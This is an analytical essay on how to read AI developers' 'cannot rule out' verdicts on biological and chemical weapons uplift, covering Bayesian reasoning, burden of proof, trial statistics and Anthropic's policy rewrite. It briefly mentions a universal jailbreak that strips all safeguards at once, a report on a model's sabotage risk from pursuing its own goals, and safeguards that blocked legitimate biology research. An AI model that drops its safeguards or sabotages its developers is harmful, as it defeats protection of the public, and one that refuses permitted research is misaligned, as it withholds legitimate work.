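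In a 2024 blog post, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti called this imbalance between failing and passing a "weird one-directionality". Epoch AI also called a high benchmark score "highly ambiguous". Righetti wanted developers to work backwards from a test that nearly everyone would accept as proof. His example was a trial in which non-experts spend three months trying to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. A large gap between the groups would be strong evidence of danger because a harmless model would be unlikely to produce one. Even for this trial, he was unsure whether 5% or 50% of the participants would have to succeed.

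Several weak results can add up, so a developer that uses more than one test may have stronger evidence than any single test provides. If a model passed three separate tests, each with the first row's pass rates, the probability would rise from 10% to about 43%. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so that a harmless model that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. But question sets on virology, laboratory protocols and weapons-related biology draw on much of the same knowledge. A harmless model with that knowledge would tend to pass all of them, so the third pass would raise the probability much less than the first.

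Failing a test also isn't evidence of safety if the test measures the capability poorly. On a SecureBio test about evading the screening of DNA orders, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Even a "low concern" result required meeting them for all ten. Anthropic did not treat this as evidence that the model was safe, because it thought the automatic grading might reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. It plans to retire the test.

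Anthropic's account of its own difficulties fits the arithmetic. In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that the rule-out tests for its higher thresholds, including CBRN-4, which concerns state weapons programmes, were early proxies for each threshold. High scores on these tests were making confident exclusions harder, so the difficulty was partly that the tests had stopped providing reassurance. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a suite of biology tasks, but in an expert uplift trial it was slightly less helpful to participants, who also made slightly more critical errors with it. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CBRN-4, but said the exclusion was "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like".

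Measuring a test's sensitivity directly would require a collection of models already known to have the capability, and nobody has one. The prior is a matter of judgment. The calculation can therefore show whether a result is evidence for or against the capability, and roughly how strong that evidence is, but it cannot turn a published score into a probability.

### One sentence, two assessors

Two hypothetical assessors read the same results for a model. One doubts that text from a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory skills and starts with a probability of about 1%. The other thinks missing information is the main obstacle for a novice and starts at about 44%. The model passes the rule-out test from the first row of the table. If both apply Bayes' theorem correctly, the first ends up at about 2% and the second at about 60%.

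Two assessors can both correctly and sincerely sign the sentence "we cannot rule out that this model would significantly help a novice", even if one thinks the model is almost certainly harmless and the other thinks it is probably dangerous. A reader who has only the sentence cannot tell which of them wrote it.

After the release of Opus 4, Epoch AI largely agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule out the ASL-3 capability. It also concluded that the existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These conclusions are consistent if most of the tests were designed to rule the capability out, but a reader who takes "cannot rule out" to mean "probable" would find them hard to reconcile.

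Adding "clearly" or "confidently", as Anthropic did, makes the sentence harder to convert into a number. A research note from the National Intelligence University treats the probability of an event and an analyst's confidence in that probability as "distinct but related" judgments. An assessor might put the chance of a capability at 3% but have little confidence in the estimate because the tests were poor. Neither that assessor nor a colleague who was quite sure the chance was 50% could "confidently" rule the capability out.

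Even a precise probability that a model could significantly help a novice, such as 60%, is compatible with almost any view about how many novices want to build a weapon, how many would persist, and how many people would die if one succeeded. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about whether the model passed CB-1, yet it called the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic worded its doubt about CB-1 in much the same way but called the risk "low" instead of "very low". Wider access may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic sold a version of Mythos 5.1 to the public but had not made Mythos Preview generally available.

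### What the change in wording is worth

A defender of the probability reading can accept all of this but reply that Anthropic used to rule the capability out and then stopped. Even if "cannot rule out" fits almost any probability, that change should still be informative.

The change in wording does count, but how much depends on the reason for it. Suppose two successive models each have a 10% prior, and the earlier one fails the rule-out test while the later one passes. The probability is then about 1% for the earlier model and 17% for the later one, roughly a sixteenfold difference. Most of that difference comes from the earlier model's failure, which lowered its probability from 10% to about 1%. The later model's pass raised its probability only from 10% to 17%.

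The wording can also change because assessors stop trusting a test. If they had lowered their estimate from 10% to 1% because the model failed a test, and then decided that the test measured nothing useful, they would go back to 10% without having learned anything new about the model. The wording can also change while the probability stays the same, if assessors come to see a mistake as more serious and demand more evidence before ignoring the possibility, as they should under Lewis's rule.

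The comparison is most useful when the same people apply the same standard at the same time. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it ruled out the need for ASL-3 in Sonnet 4 but not in Opus 4. This suggests that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was more likely to have the capability, but not how much more likely. If Anthropic's cut-off was 5%, the two probabilities could have been 4% and 6%, or 1% and 60%. If two companies use different cut-offs, even the ranking of their models is unreliable.

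The change also happens only once. After a developer stops ruling out a capability, the probability can keep rising while the phrase stays the same. Anthropic expressed similar doubt about CB-1 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A reader tracking the trend from those statements alone would see almost no change.

A flat exclusion can likewise hide a change in confidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, endorsed what it called Anthropic's conclusion that the model was "unlikely" to cross CB-2. Anthropic had written that the model does not cross it, and the reviewers added the likelihood themselves. Anthropic was more informative in June, when it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That comparison gave no number, but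 it showed readers that Anthropic's confidence had fallen while its verdict stayed the same.

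## The reading as a choice of who must prove what

A verdict also depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which conclusion a developer adopts when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, and nobody takes the acquittal as a measure of how likely the defendant is to be guilty. A "cannot rule out" finding may likewise mean only that the developer had to show its model fell short of the threshold and failed to do so.

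### The affirmative case

Anthropic's original policy of 2023 relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds" instead, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It made the change because tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or give a warning well below the level of real concern, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

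The change also moved the burden of proof to the developer. A model that fails a fixed test can stay under the lighter protections without further argument, but when the developer must make an affirmative case, the model stays there only if that case succeeds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when it released Opus 4, lists what the case had to contain. Anthropic had to map the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model and argue convincingly that it had not overlooked any that carried substantial risk. Its tests had to provide "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results. It also had to forecast informally whether more training and better techniques would raise the scores before the next full round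 of testing.

A model could fall short of this standard without being dangerous. Anthropic left a margin for improvements in the months after testing, so a model that was below the threshold in May might fail because of what people could get it to do by November. The testers might also run out of time or lose confidence in an important test. At the extreme, a developer bound by such a rule might run no tests at all. It would then have to apply the stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model met the standard. It could truthfully say that it was unable to rule out the capability, but readers would learn nothing about the model from that statement.

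When Anthropic announced the Opus 4 safeguards, it restated the rule that a model needs stronger protections until the company has established that the model is a safe distance below the threshold. Under that rule, "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" means that Anthropic had not yet established this.

This would explain why the company published no probability, since its rule did not require one. It would also explain how two assessors who put the chance that the model has the capability at 2% and 60% could sign the same finding, since both think the case for clearing the model is incomplete.

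This reading does not fit everything Anthropic wrote. A rule that simply presumes danger until safety is shown needs no evidence of danger. Yet Anthropic supported its verdict on Opus 4 with evidence that the model was better than its predecessors at worrying tasks, so the finding carried some information about the model as well as about the rule.

The rule also had a weak point, because Anthropic both argued the case and judged it, and "sufficiently far" had no number attached. Anthropic had dropped an earlier numerical buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In a court, the side with the burden of proof does not decide whether it has met that burden. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment and favoured having third parties judge such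 arguments.

OpenAI's finding on ChatGPT agent is harder to classify. The company reported a lack of "definitive evidence", as a developer would if it had to prove danger, but then applied the safeguards, as it would if it had to prove safety.

### A study that presumes no uplift

Amazon has used the opposite default. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights on an unreleased model. The trial produced 527 usable red teams (here, people playing the part of an attacker) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

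The biology participants had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had no degree in one. One group of 45 spent a day writing an attack plan with a search engine and no model, and a second day revising it with the model. Another 45 people wrote a plan without the model, and 49 wrote one with it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Amazon could therefore compare plans written from scratch with and without the model, and the first group's plans before and after revision.

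Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if at least one of the specialists' measures met all of these conditions:

- The difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would have to reach 0.25%.
- The difference was at least 10% of the length of the scale.
- Both conditions held for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

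These conditions are reasonable. A study with dozens of measures will produce a few significant differences by chance if nobody corrects for their number, and a difference can be significant but too small to matter. Gupta and colleagues wanted to be confident that any uplift they reported was a real improvement "rather than statistical noise". But a rule that excludes more noise also misses more real effects. Suppose a model gives real help and each of the two comparisons has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of both detecting it would be only 36%.

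The requirement that uplift appear in both comparisons is the hardest to justify on safety grounds. A model that helps a novice write a plan from scratch is worrying even if it cannot improve an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects moved significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational, non-scientific parts of existing plans, but Amazon did not count this as material uplift.

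Only the radiological domain met the test. Biology showed no material uplift, although 19% of the specialists' ratings put the model's instruction at expert level or higher, exceeding the 10% threshold for that measure. These results are compatible because a novice might receive expert-level instruction and still write a plan no better than one based on a search engine. The 19% describes the quality of the instruction that people with the model received, which Amazon did not compare with a control group. Biology also had the lowest share of expert ratings of the four domains, compared with 69% for chemical weapons.

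Another of Amazon's measures was more sensitive to the choice of rule. The specialists estimated how likely each model-assisted plan was to cause mass casualties, and Amazon compared the averages with a threshold based on historical plots, which was 4% for biology. The technical specialists' average was 2.6% and the operational specialists' was 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, so biology stayed below the threshold. That choice is defensible because an attack has to succeed both technically and operationally, but the higher figure would have put biology above the threshold.

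The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how large a biological uplift the data would have excluded. "No material uplift" means no measure met all the conditions. The true uplift may have been zero, too small to count, or large enough to count but missed.

The same default applied to Amazon's follow-up. After the radiological result, the company changed the model's training and its content filters, retested the model, and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Under Amazon's rule, a small retest is more likely to give this result than a large one, regardless of how well the changes worked. To its credit, Amazon described its decision rule in enough detail for readers to see which side has the burden of proof. Anthropic published no comparable rule for deciding when a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

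### One trial, two conclusions

A hypothetical trial shows how much can depend on the default. Researchers ask 150 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Half of them have only the internet, and 15 of these 75 (20%) succeed. The other 75 also have an AI model, and 19 (25.3%) succeed, a difference of 5.3 percentage points.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce such a difference. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/75 + 0.253 × 0.747/75), or about 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about -8 to +19 points. The data are therefore compatible with the model making novices somewhat worse at the task or nearly doubling their success rate.

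A significance test starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least this large in either direction, and here it is about 0.44. Researchers usually reject the assumption only if the p-value is below 0.05, so in this case they keep it and report "no uplift shown".

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The assessors choose a margin, the largest uplift they would treat as negligible. Suppose they choose 10 points. They then assume that the true uplift is at least 10 points and calculate how often a trial would show a gap of 5.3 points or less. This would happen about one time in four, which is too often to reject the assumption, so they report "uplift above a 10-point margin not ruled out". A full equivalence test would also check whether the model makes people much worse at the task, but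 only the upper limit matters here.

Both reports are correct, and they describe the same data. Other results would have separated the two questions more clearly:

| Successes without and with the model | Difference and 95% interval, in points | If "no uplift" is the default | If "uplift above 10 points" is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 75, 19 of 75 | +5.3 (-8.0 to +18.7) | No uplift shown | Not ruled out |
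| 15 of 75, 26 of 75 | +14.7 (+0.6 to +28.7) | Uplift shown | Not ruled out |
| 15 of 75, 13 of 75 | -2.7 (-15.1 to +9.8) | No uplift shown | Ruled out |
| 150 of 750, 190 of 750 | +5.3 (+1.1 to +9.6) | Uplift shown | Ruled out |

With 15 successes in the internet group, neither test rejects its default if the model group has 14 to 25 successes. The significance test finds uplift only at 26 or more, and the equivalence test clears the model only at 13 or fewer, which is below the internet group's total.

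A small trial usually leaves the default conclusion in place, whichever one that is. If the model raised the true success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about three times in ten. If the model made no difference, the trial would rule out a 10-point uplift only about one time in three. A developer that reports "no uplift" unless a trial proves otherwise therefore has an incentive to run a small trial, which is more likely to give a reassuring result, while a developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a large one.

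Statisticians have long warned against treating "not significant" as "no difference". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this error a far greater problem than giving importance to effects that are significant but trivial. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, found that medical researchers still commonly misinterpreted non-significant results from randomised trials.

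Amazon required an observed difference of at least 10% of the scale before it would report uplift. In an equivalence test, the same figure would be the margin, a maximum that the whole confidence interval would have to stay below before assessors could clear the model. The first trial in the table meets neither standard. Its observed difference of 5.3 points is too small to count as uplift, but its confidence interval extends too far above that to rule uplift out.

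### Whether a developer can prove a negative

A common objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody can prove a negative. If that were true, no developer could prove any model safe, and a "cannot rule out" finding would be uninformative because it would apply to every model.

The objection is correct about an uplift of exactly zero. Every confidence interval has some width, so even a huge trial cannot exclude a tiny uplift. But Anthropic's threshold is about significant help, so the company only has to exclude help above some margin. Once the assessors choose that margin, data can support the claim. The trial of 1,500 people in the last row of the table shows that the model helps and also rules out an uplift of more than 10 points. Drug regulators use similar reasoning when they approve a generic medicine because its absorption in the body is within a set margin of the original's.

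A non-significant result can still be evidence for safety if the assessors compare "no effect" with a specific alternative. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron make this argument for medical trials in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*. The result of the invented trial of 150 people is about seven times more likely if the true uplift is zero than if it is 20 points, so it is useful evidence against a very large effect. It is no evidence against an uplift of 10 points, because the observed uplift of 5.3 points is slightly closer to 10 than to zero.

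The objection is more persuasive as a complaint about the cost of trials. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed with or without a model. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a 10-point uplift, about 1,000 to exclude five points, and about 25,000 to exclude one. If even a one-point uplift would worry assessors, they may never be able to afford a large enough trial. When a developer says that it cannot rule out a capability but doesn't say how small an uplift it wanted to exclude, readers cannot tell whether it needed a somewhat larger trial or one too large to run.

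A negative can also be proved without trials, by showing that the model lacks an ability the dangerous task requires. Anthropic planned to do this for its 2025 thresholds on automating AI research. It would consider both ruled out if a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Rule-out tests in biology work the same way, as long as models still fail them. Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4 also shows that a model could meet the company's own standard for clearance.

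### Comparison with models already released

Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, use a different default. They ask only whether a new model is more dangerous than existing open models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 and about twice the 31% reference score for experts. But four of the other models scored within one percentage point of Beam, and Beam came eleventh on a test of DNA design. Reflection concluded that Beam's capabilities were within the existing range.

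Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the same standard to a relatively small programming model. The model scored at or below the level of three open models in biology and chemistry, and Meta concluded that it posed no additional risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". Meta had already reached essentially the same conclusion in the model's technical report, *CWM* (2025).

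This comparison has the advantage of matching the developer's decision. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does little to stop an attacker and deprives everyone else of something useful.

But a developer can meet this standard without showing that any of the models is safe. Beam's "Limited" rating could be correct even if all 13 models in the comparison could significantly help a novice. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem with their fixed baselines of 2023 and 2021, whereas every open model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

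Reflection also drew a broader conclusion that its evidence did not support. In one trial, ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan a dangerous laboratory task. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial could not measure how much either model helped, because no group worked without AI. Seventeen of the 20 participants did score zero, which suggests that the task remained hard.

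The burden of proof also affects how developers treat tests they did not run. Meta did not examine what a malicious user could achieve by retraining its model, although anyone with the weights can retrain it. It assumed that the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, left the question for future work, and released the model. Anthropic's 2025 rule required the company to consider what attackers could achieve by retraining a model, so the same omission would have weakened its case for safety.

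### How much evidence is enough

None of these defaults follows from the data alone. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether scientists could avoid such choices by relying only on the evidence.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought that scientists make the same kind of judgment when they choose a significance level. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that an atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction,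 and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

If wrongly clearing an AI model could contribute to a pandemic, while wrongly restricting it would mainly inconvenience its users, then Rudner's principle supports Anthropic's default, and developers should demand strong evidence before concluding that a model is far below the threshold. Amazon's rule sets a high standard for reporting uplift but none for reporting its absence, which makes sense only if false alarms are the worse mistake. That may be reasonable in a scientific paper, where a false alarm could mislead other researchers, but it is harder to defend as a rule for releasing a model.

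Unnecessary safeguards can also do harm, so the principle does not always favour caution. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5, it also blocked people doing legitimate research. Rudner's argument requires weighing both kinds of mistake, and the answer could change with the strictness of the safeguards.

It is also an argument about accepting hypotheses, and a developer that makes a "cannot rule out" finding accepts neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Anthropic accepted only that its case was incomplete. It had already made the important value judgment when it wrote into its policy that an incomplete case would lead to stronger safeguards.

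Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson from Rudner's reasoning. If the right amount of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be, he argued, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because other people will use the same hypothesis to make different decisions. In his example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be strong enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, so no single verdict can suit both the vet and the doctor. Even the strictest standard would fail, because it would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability and let the vet and the doctor make their own decisions.

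Jeffrey's point applies to AI findings. A 5% chance that a model could significantly help a novice might be enough for Anthropic to switch on its classifiers, but a government considering a ban might want much stronger evidence. The government can learn from "cannot rule out" only that the model did not meet Anthropic's standard for clearance. "No material uplift" has the same limitation, since it depends on Amazon's standard for reporting uplift.

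Jeffrey's solution is harder to apply. He admitted that it needed a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis. Two assessors who start from different priors would report different probabilities after the same test result, and the result alone could not show whose prior was better. Rudner had also anticipated the proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the question of how much evidence is enough returns. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but denied that this would save Rudner's.

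The debate continued long after the 1950s. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Staff who assess AI models are in a similar position, because they must turn mixed evidence into advice on whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

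Assessors also have to make value judgments before they can calculate any probability. Someone must decide what counts as "significant" help, and a 10-point margin means treating nine extra successes among every 100 novices as negligible. Assessors can still follow part of Jeffrey's advice by publishing the confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own margins. In the invented trial of 150 people, the interval would show readers that the trial had ruled out uplifts above 20 points but not an uplift of five points.

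## The reading as a trigger for safeguards

On this reading, a developer that publishes a "cannot rule out" finding is mainly announcing that its doubt is serious enough to justify safeguards. The finding may work like a bridge closure. When engineers close a bridge because they cannot rule out a structural fault, drivers must take another road, but they do not need to know how likely the fault is.

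### Caution as the conclusion

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the Opus 4 decision to TIME magazine in May 2025. He said that if Anthropic was not sure it could exclude the risk of helping a novice terrorist, "then we want to bias towards caution" and apply the ASL-3 standard. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Kaplan denied the company knew the model was risky, but thought it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Whether a model is "close enough" depends on the purpose of the judgement, and the purpose Kaplan gave was choosing a safety standard.

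The phrase "precautionary and provisional" in Anthropic's system card supports the same interpretation, since both adjectives describe what the company did rather than what the model can do.

A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. If a "cannot rule out" finding is a trigger for safeguards, both models get the same safeguards and differ mainly in how easily Anthropic can withdraw them.

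Developers created capability thresholds to guide such decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in an issue brief that thresholds indicate "when additional action is warranted". Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company would name a "tripwire capability", such as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It would then commit to extra protections for any model with that capability. Karnofsky wanted to avoid imposing difficult and costly measures on models that posed no such risk.

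The Opus 4 decision departed from this design in one respect, because Anthropic applied safeguards when it was unsure whether the model had the capability, rather than after finding that it did. A developer that acts on doubt will sometimes apply safeguards to a harmless model, so it has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify them.

### The action threshold

Whether a "cannot rule out" finding justifies safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. Let L be the expected loss if the model has the capability and the developer releases the model without safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. The safeguards cost C and prevent a fraction r of that loss.

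Without safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, the developer pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The safeguards are worth their cost if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL. Dividing by rL then gives the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth taking:

p* = C / (rL)

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $10 billion and r is 0.5, so the safeguards would avert $5 billion of losses if the model had the capability. The action threshold is then 0.4% if the safeguards cost $20 million and 40% if they cost $2 billion. An assessor who puts the probability at 5% expects the safeguards to avert $250 million of losses, and so should adopt them at $20 million but reject them at $2 billion, given the same evidence about the model.

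The action threshold, p*, rises as safeguards become less effective. If they avert only a quarter of the loss instead of half, p* doubles, to 0.8% at the lower price and 80% at the higher one. Anthropic's bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in its ASL-3 protections, a prompt that can make a system drop all its safeguards at once, which the company then patched.

The action threshold also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. A developer that counted only a tenth of L would have a threshold of 4% for the $20 million safeguards and 400% for the $2 billion safeguards, so it would reject the more expensive ones even if it were certain that the model had the capability.

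### What acting reveals about belief

Outsiders can see what a developer does but not the probability estimate behind it. If a developer follows the formula and adopts the $20 million safeguards, outsiders can infer that its estimate is above 0.4%, but it could be 1% or 99%. If they also learn that the developer would have rejected the same safeguards at $2 billion, they can infer that its estimate is below 40%, which still leaves a hundredfold range. Adopting a precaution sets only a lower bound on the developer's estimate, and that bound is informative only if the precaution was expensive.

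Even this lower bound assumes that outsiders know C, r and L, and that the developer acts only to avert the loss. Anthropic also wanted to develop and refine the ASL-3 protections before it needed them. If that practice was worth $15 million in the example, the net cost of the safeguards falls to $5 million and the action threshold to 0.1%. If it was worth more than the safeguards cost, Anthropic would have adopted them even for a model it believed harmless, and outsiders could infer nothing about its belief from the decision.

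A company may also act because its policy requires it to. In that case, it made the trade-off when it wrote the policy, perhaps with different downsides in mind.

Kaplan told TIME things about the evidence that readers could not infer from the decision alone. He said that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a pandemic virus with the model's help, and that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the uplift trials than Google search or earlier models. The strength of these claims does not depend on how much the safeguards cost.

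### Opus 4 and its ready-made safeguards

If a finding mainly announces an action, developers should be more willing to publish it when the action is cheap. Two models with identical test results could then receive different findings because safeguards for one would cost much more.

Opus 4 fits this prediction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began implementing the ASL-3 protections when Sonnet 3.7 was its most recent model. Anthropic had therefore paid for much of the work before it released Opus 4, and money already spent does not count towards C. The running costs were tolerable. The shorter announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, calls the classifiers' extra computing cost "moderate" and says that they might occasionally affect legitimate questions. Anthropic limited such errors by concentrating on long weapons-related workflows rather than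 single facts that anyone could look up.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the burden low. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan told TIME that "we really don't want to impact customers". Delaying Opus 4 until the protections existed would probably have cost much more than switching them on. Anthropic didn't face that delay, though it might have reached the same verdict if it had.

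Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 suggests that the evidence mattered too. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, with the same protections available, and cleared it for ASL-2. Unless the safeguards would have been much more of a burden on Sonnet 4, that burden cannot explain why the two decisions differed.

The safeguards also took considerable work, though they were less of a burden than a delay would have been. Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, later said the work involved many departments, which had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle complaints from customers whose questions were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

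### More expensive thresholds

Anthropic's higher thresholds are a better test because crossing them carried more severe consequences. Under the 2025 policy, a model that reached CBRN-4, the threshold for helping states' weapons programmes, would have needed ASL-4 protections. Anthropic never fully defined these protections, but Karnofsky thought people generally took them to include defending the model's weights against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

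C was therefore enormous in the formula. Anthropic still ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while admitting that this was less clear than it would have liked. It had earlier had doubts about whether Opus 4 reached the threshold with the smaller C, and in that case it did not rule the threshold out.

Karnofsky has acknowledged that declaring a model had crossed CBRN-4 or the highest threshold for automating AI research could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that this put him under enormous pressure to find that the models lacked these capabilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He was not neutral, because he used the pressure as one of his arguments for changing the policy, but his account is the most direct evidence that the people who reached the verdicts knew how damaging a positive one could be.

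Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, fits the cost explanation less well. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it did not want to rely only on subjective assessments. It had therefore already done much of what crossing the threshold would have required, yet it still reported that the model had not crossed it.

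### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after that note, Anthropic replaced its policy. In the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it admitted that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and called the resulting period of doubt a "zone of ambiguity". The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reuses that phrase.

Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Biology was the clearest example. He wrote that in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from novices was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

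Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic intends to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. Its collective-action argument for the change is that if a careful developer paused to build protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

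For known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that each AI developer make "a strong argument" that using its products or stealing its model weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is wider for novel weapons. Its plan still starts from ASL-3, but it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

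The affirmative case in the 2025 policy was about a model's capabilities. With the move to strong arguments, a developer instead has to address the harm that remains likely once protections are in place. It could therefore make a strong argument about a model that it knows to be dangerous without protections. Whether the model has crossed the novice threshold then matters less, since Anthropic intends to keep the protections anyway.

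Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. That promise had always been weaker than it looked because, as GovAI pointed out, a footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. The revised policy did not weaken any protections already in force.

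### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a company can assess risk more honestly if no conclusion would force it to stop work. He also thought a pause by one company would achieve little while the evidence was ambiguous, because others would see it as a false alarm and some competitors would welcome the chance to get ahead.

He still saw some value in public targets. He believed the need to meet ASL-3 had made Anthropic's classifiers more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. That target was ambitious but achievable, whereas the ASL-4 targets were so far out of reach that staff could only attempt long shots or make small improvements and hope they would not need to meet the standard soon.

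Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the old levels were meant to force Anthropic to act even when acting was expensive, or at least to admit that it had not. Under the new policy, no model has to pass a fixed test before release, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments are strong. Mowshowitz thought that a company could always find an argument to convince itself if the release mattered enough.

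He also repeated another critic's point that if Anthropic could not trust itself to measure a capability accurately when the result might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself had failed, though it had at least noticed the failure.

This reply is consistent with the view that burdensome consequences distort assessments. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's new risk reports were more likely to be honest and complete because they could not block a release. The disagreement is about Karnofsky's remedy, which should make the verdicts more informative, but only by making them matter less. A company can honestly publish a finding that commits it to nothing and then ignore the finding.

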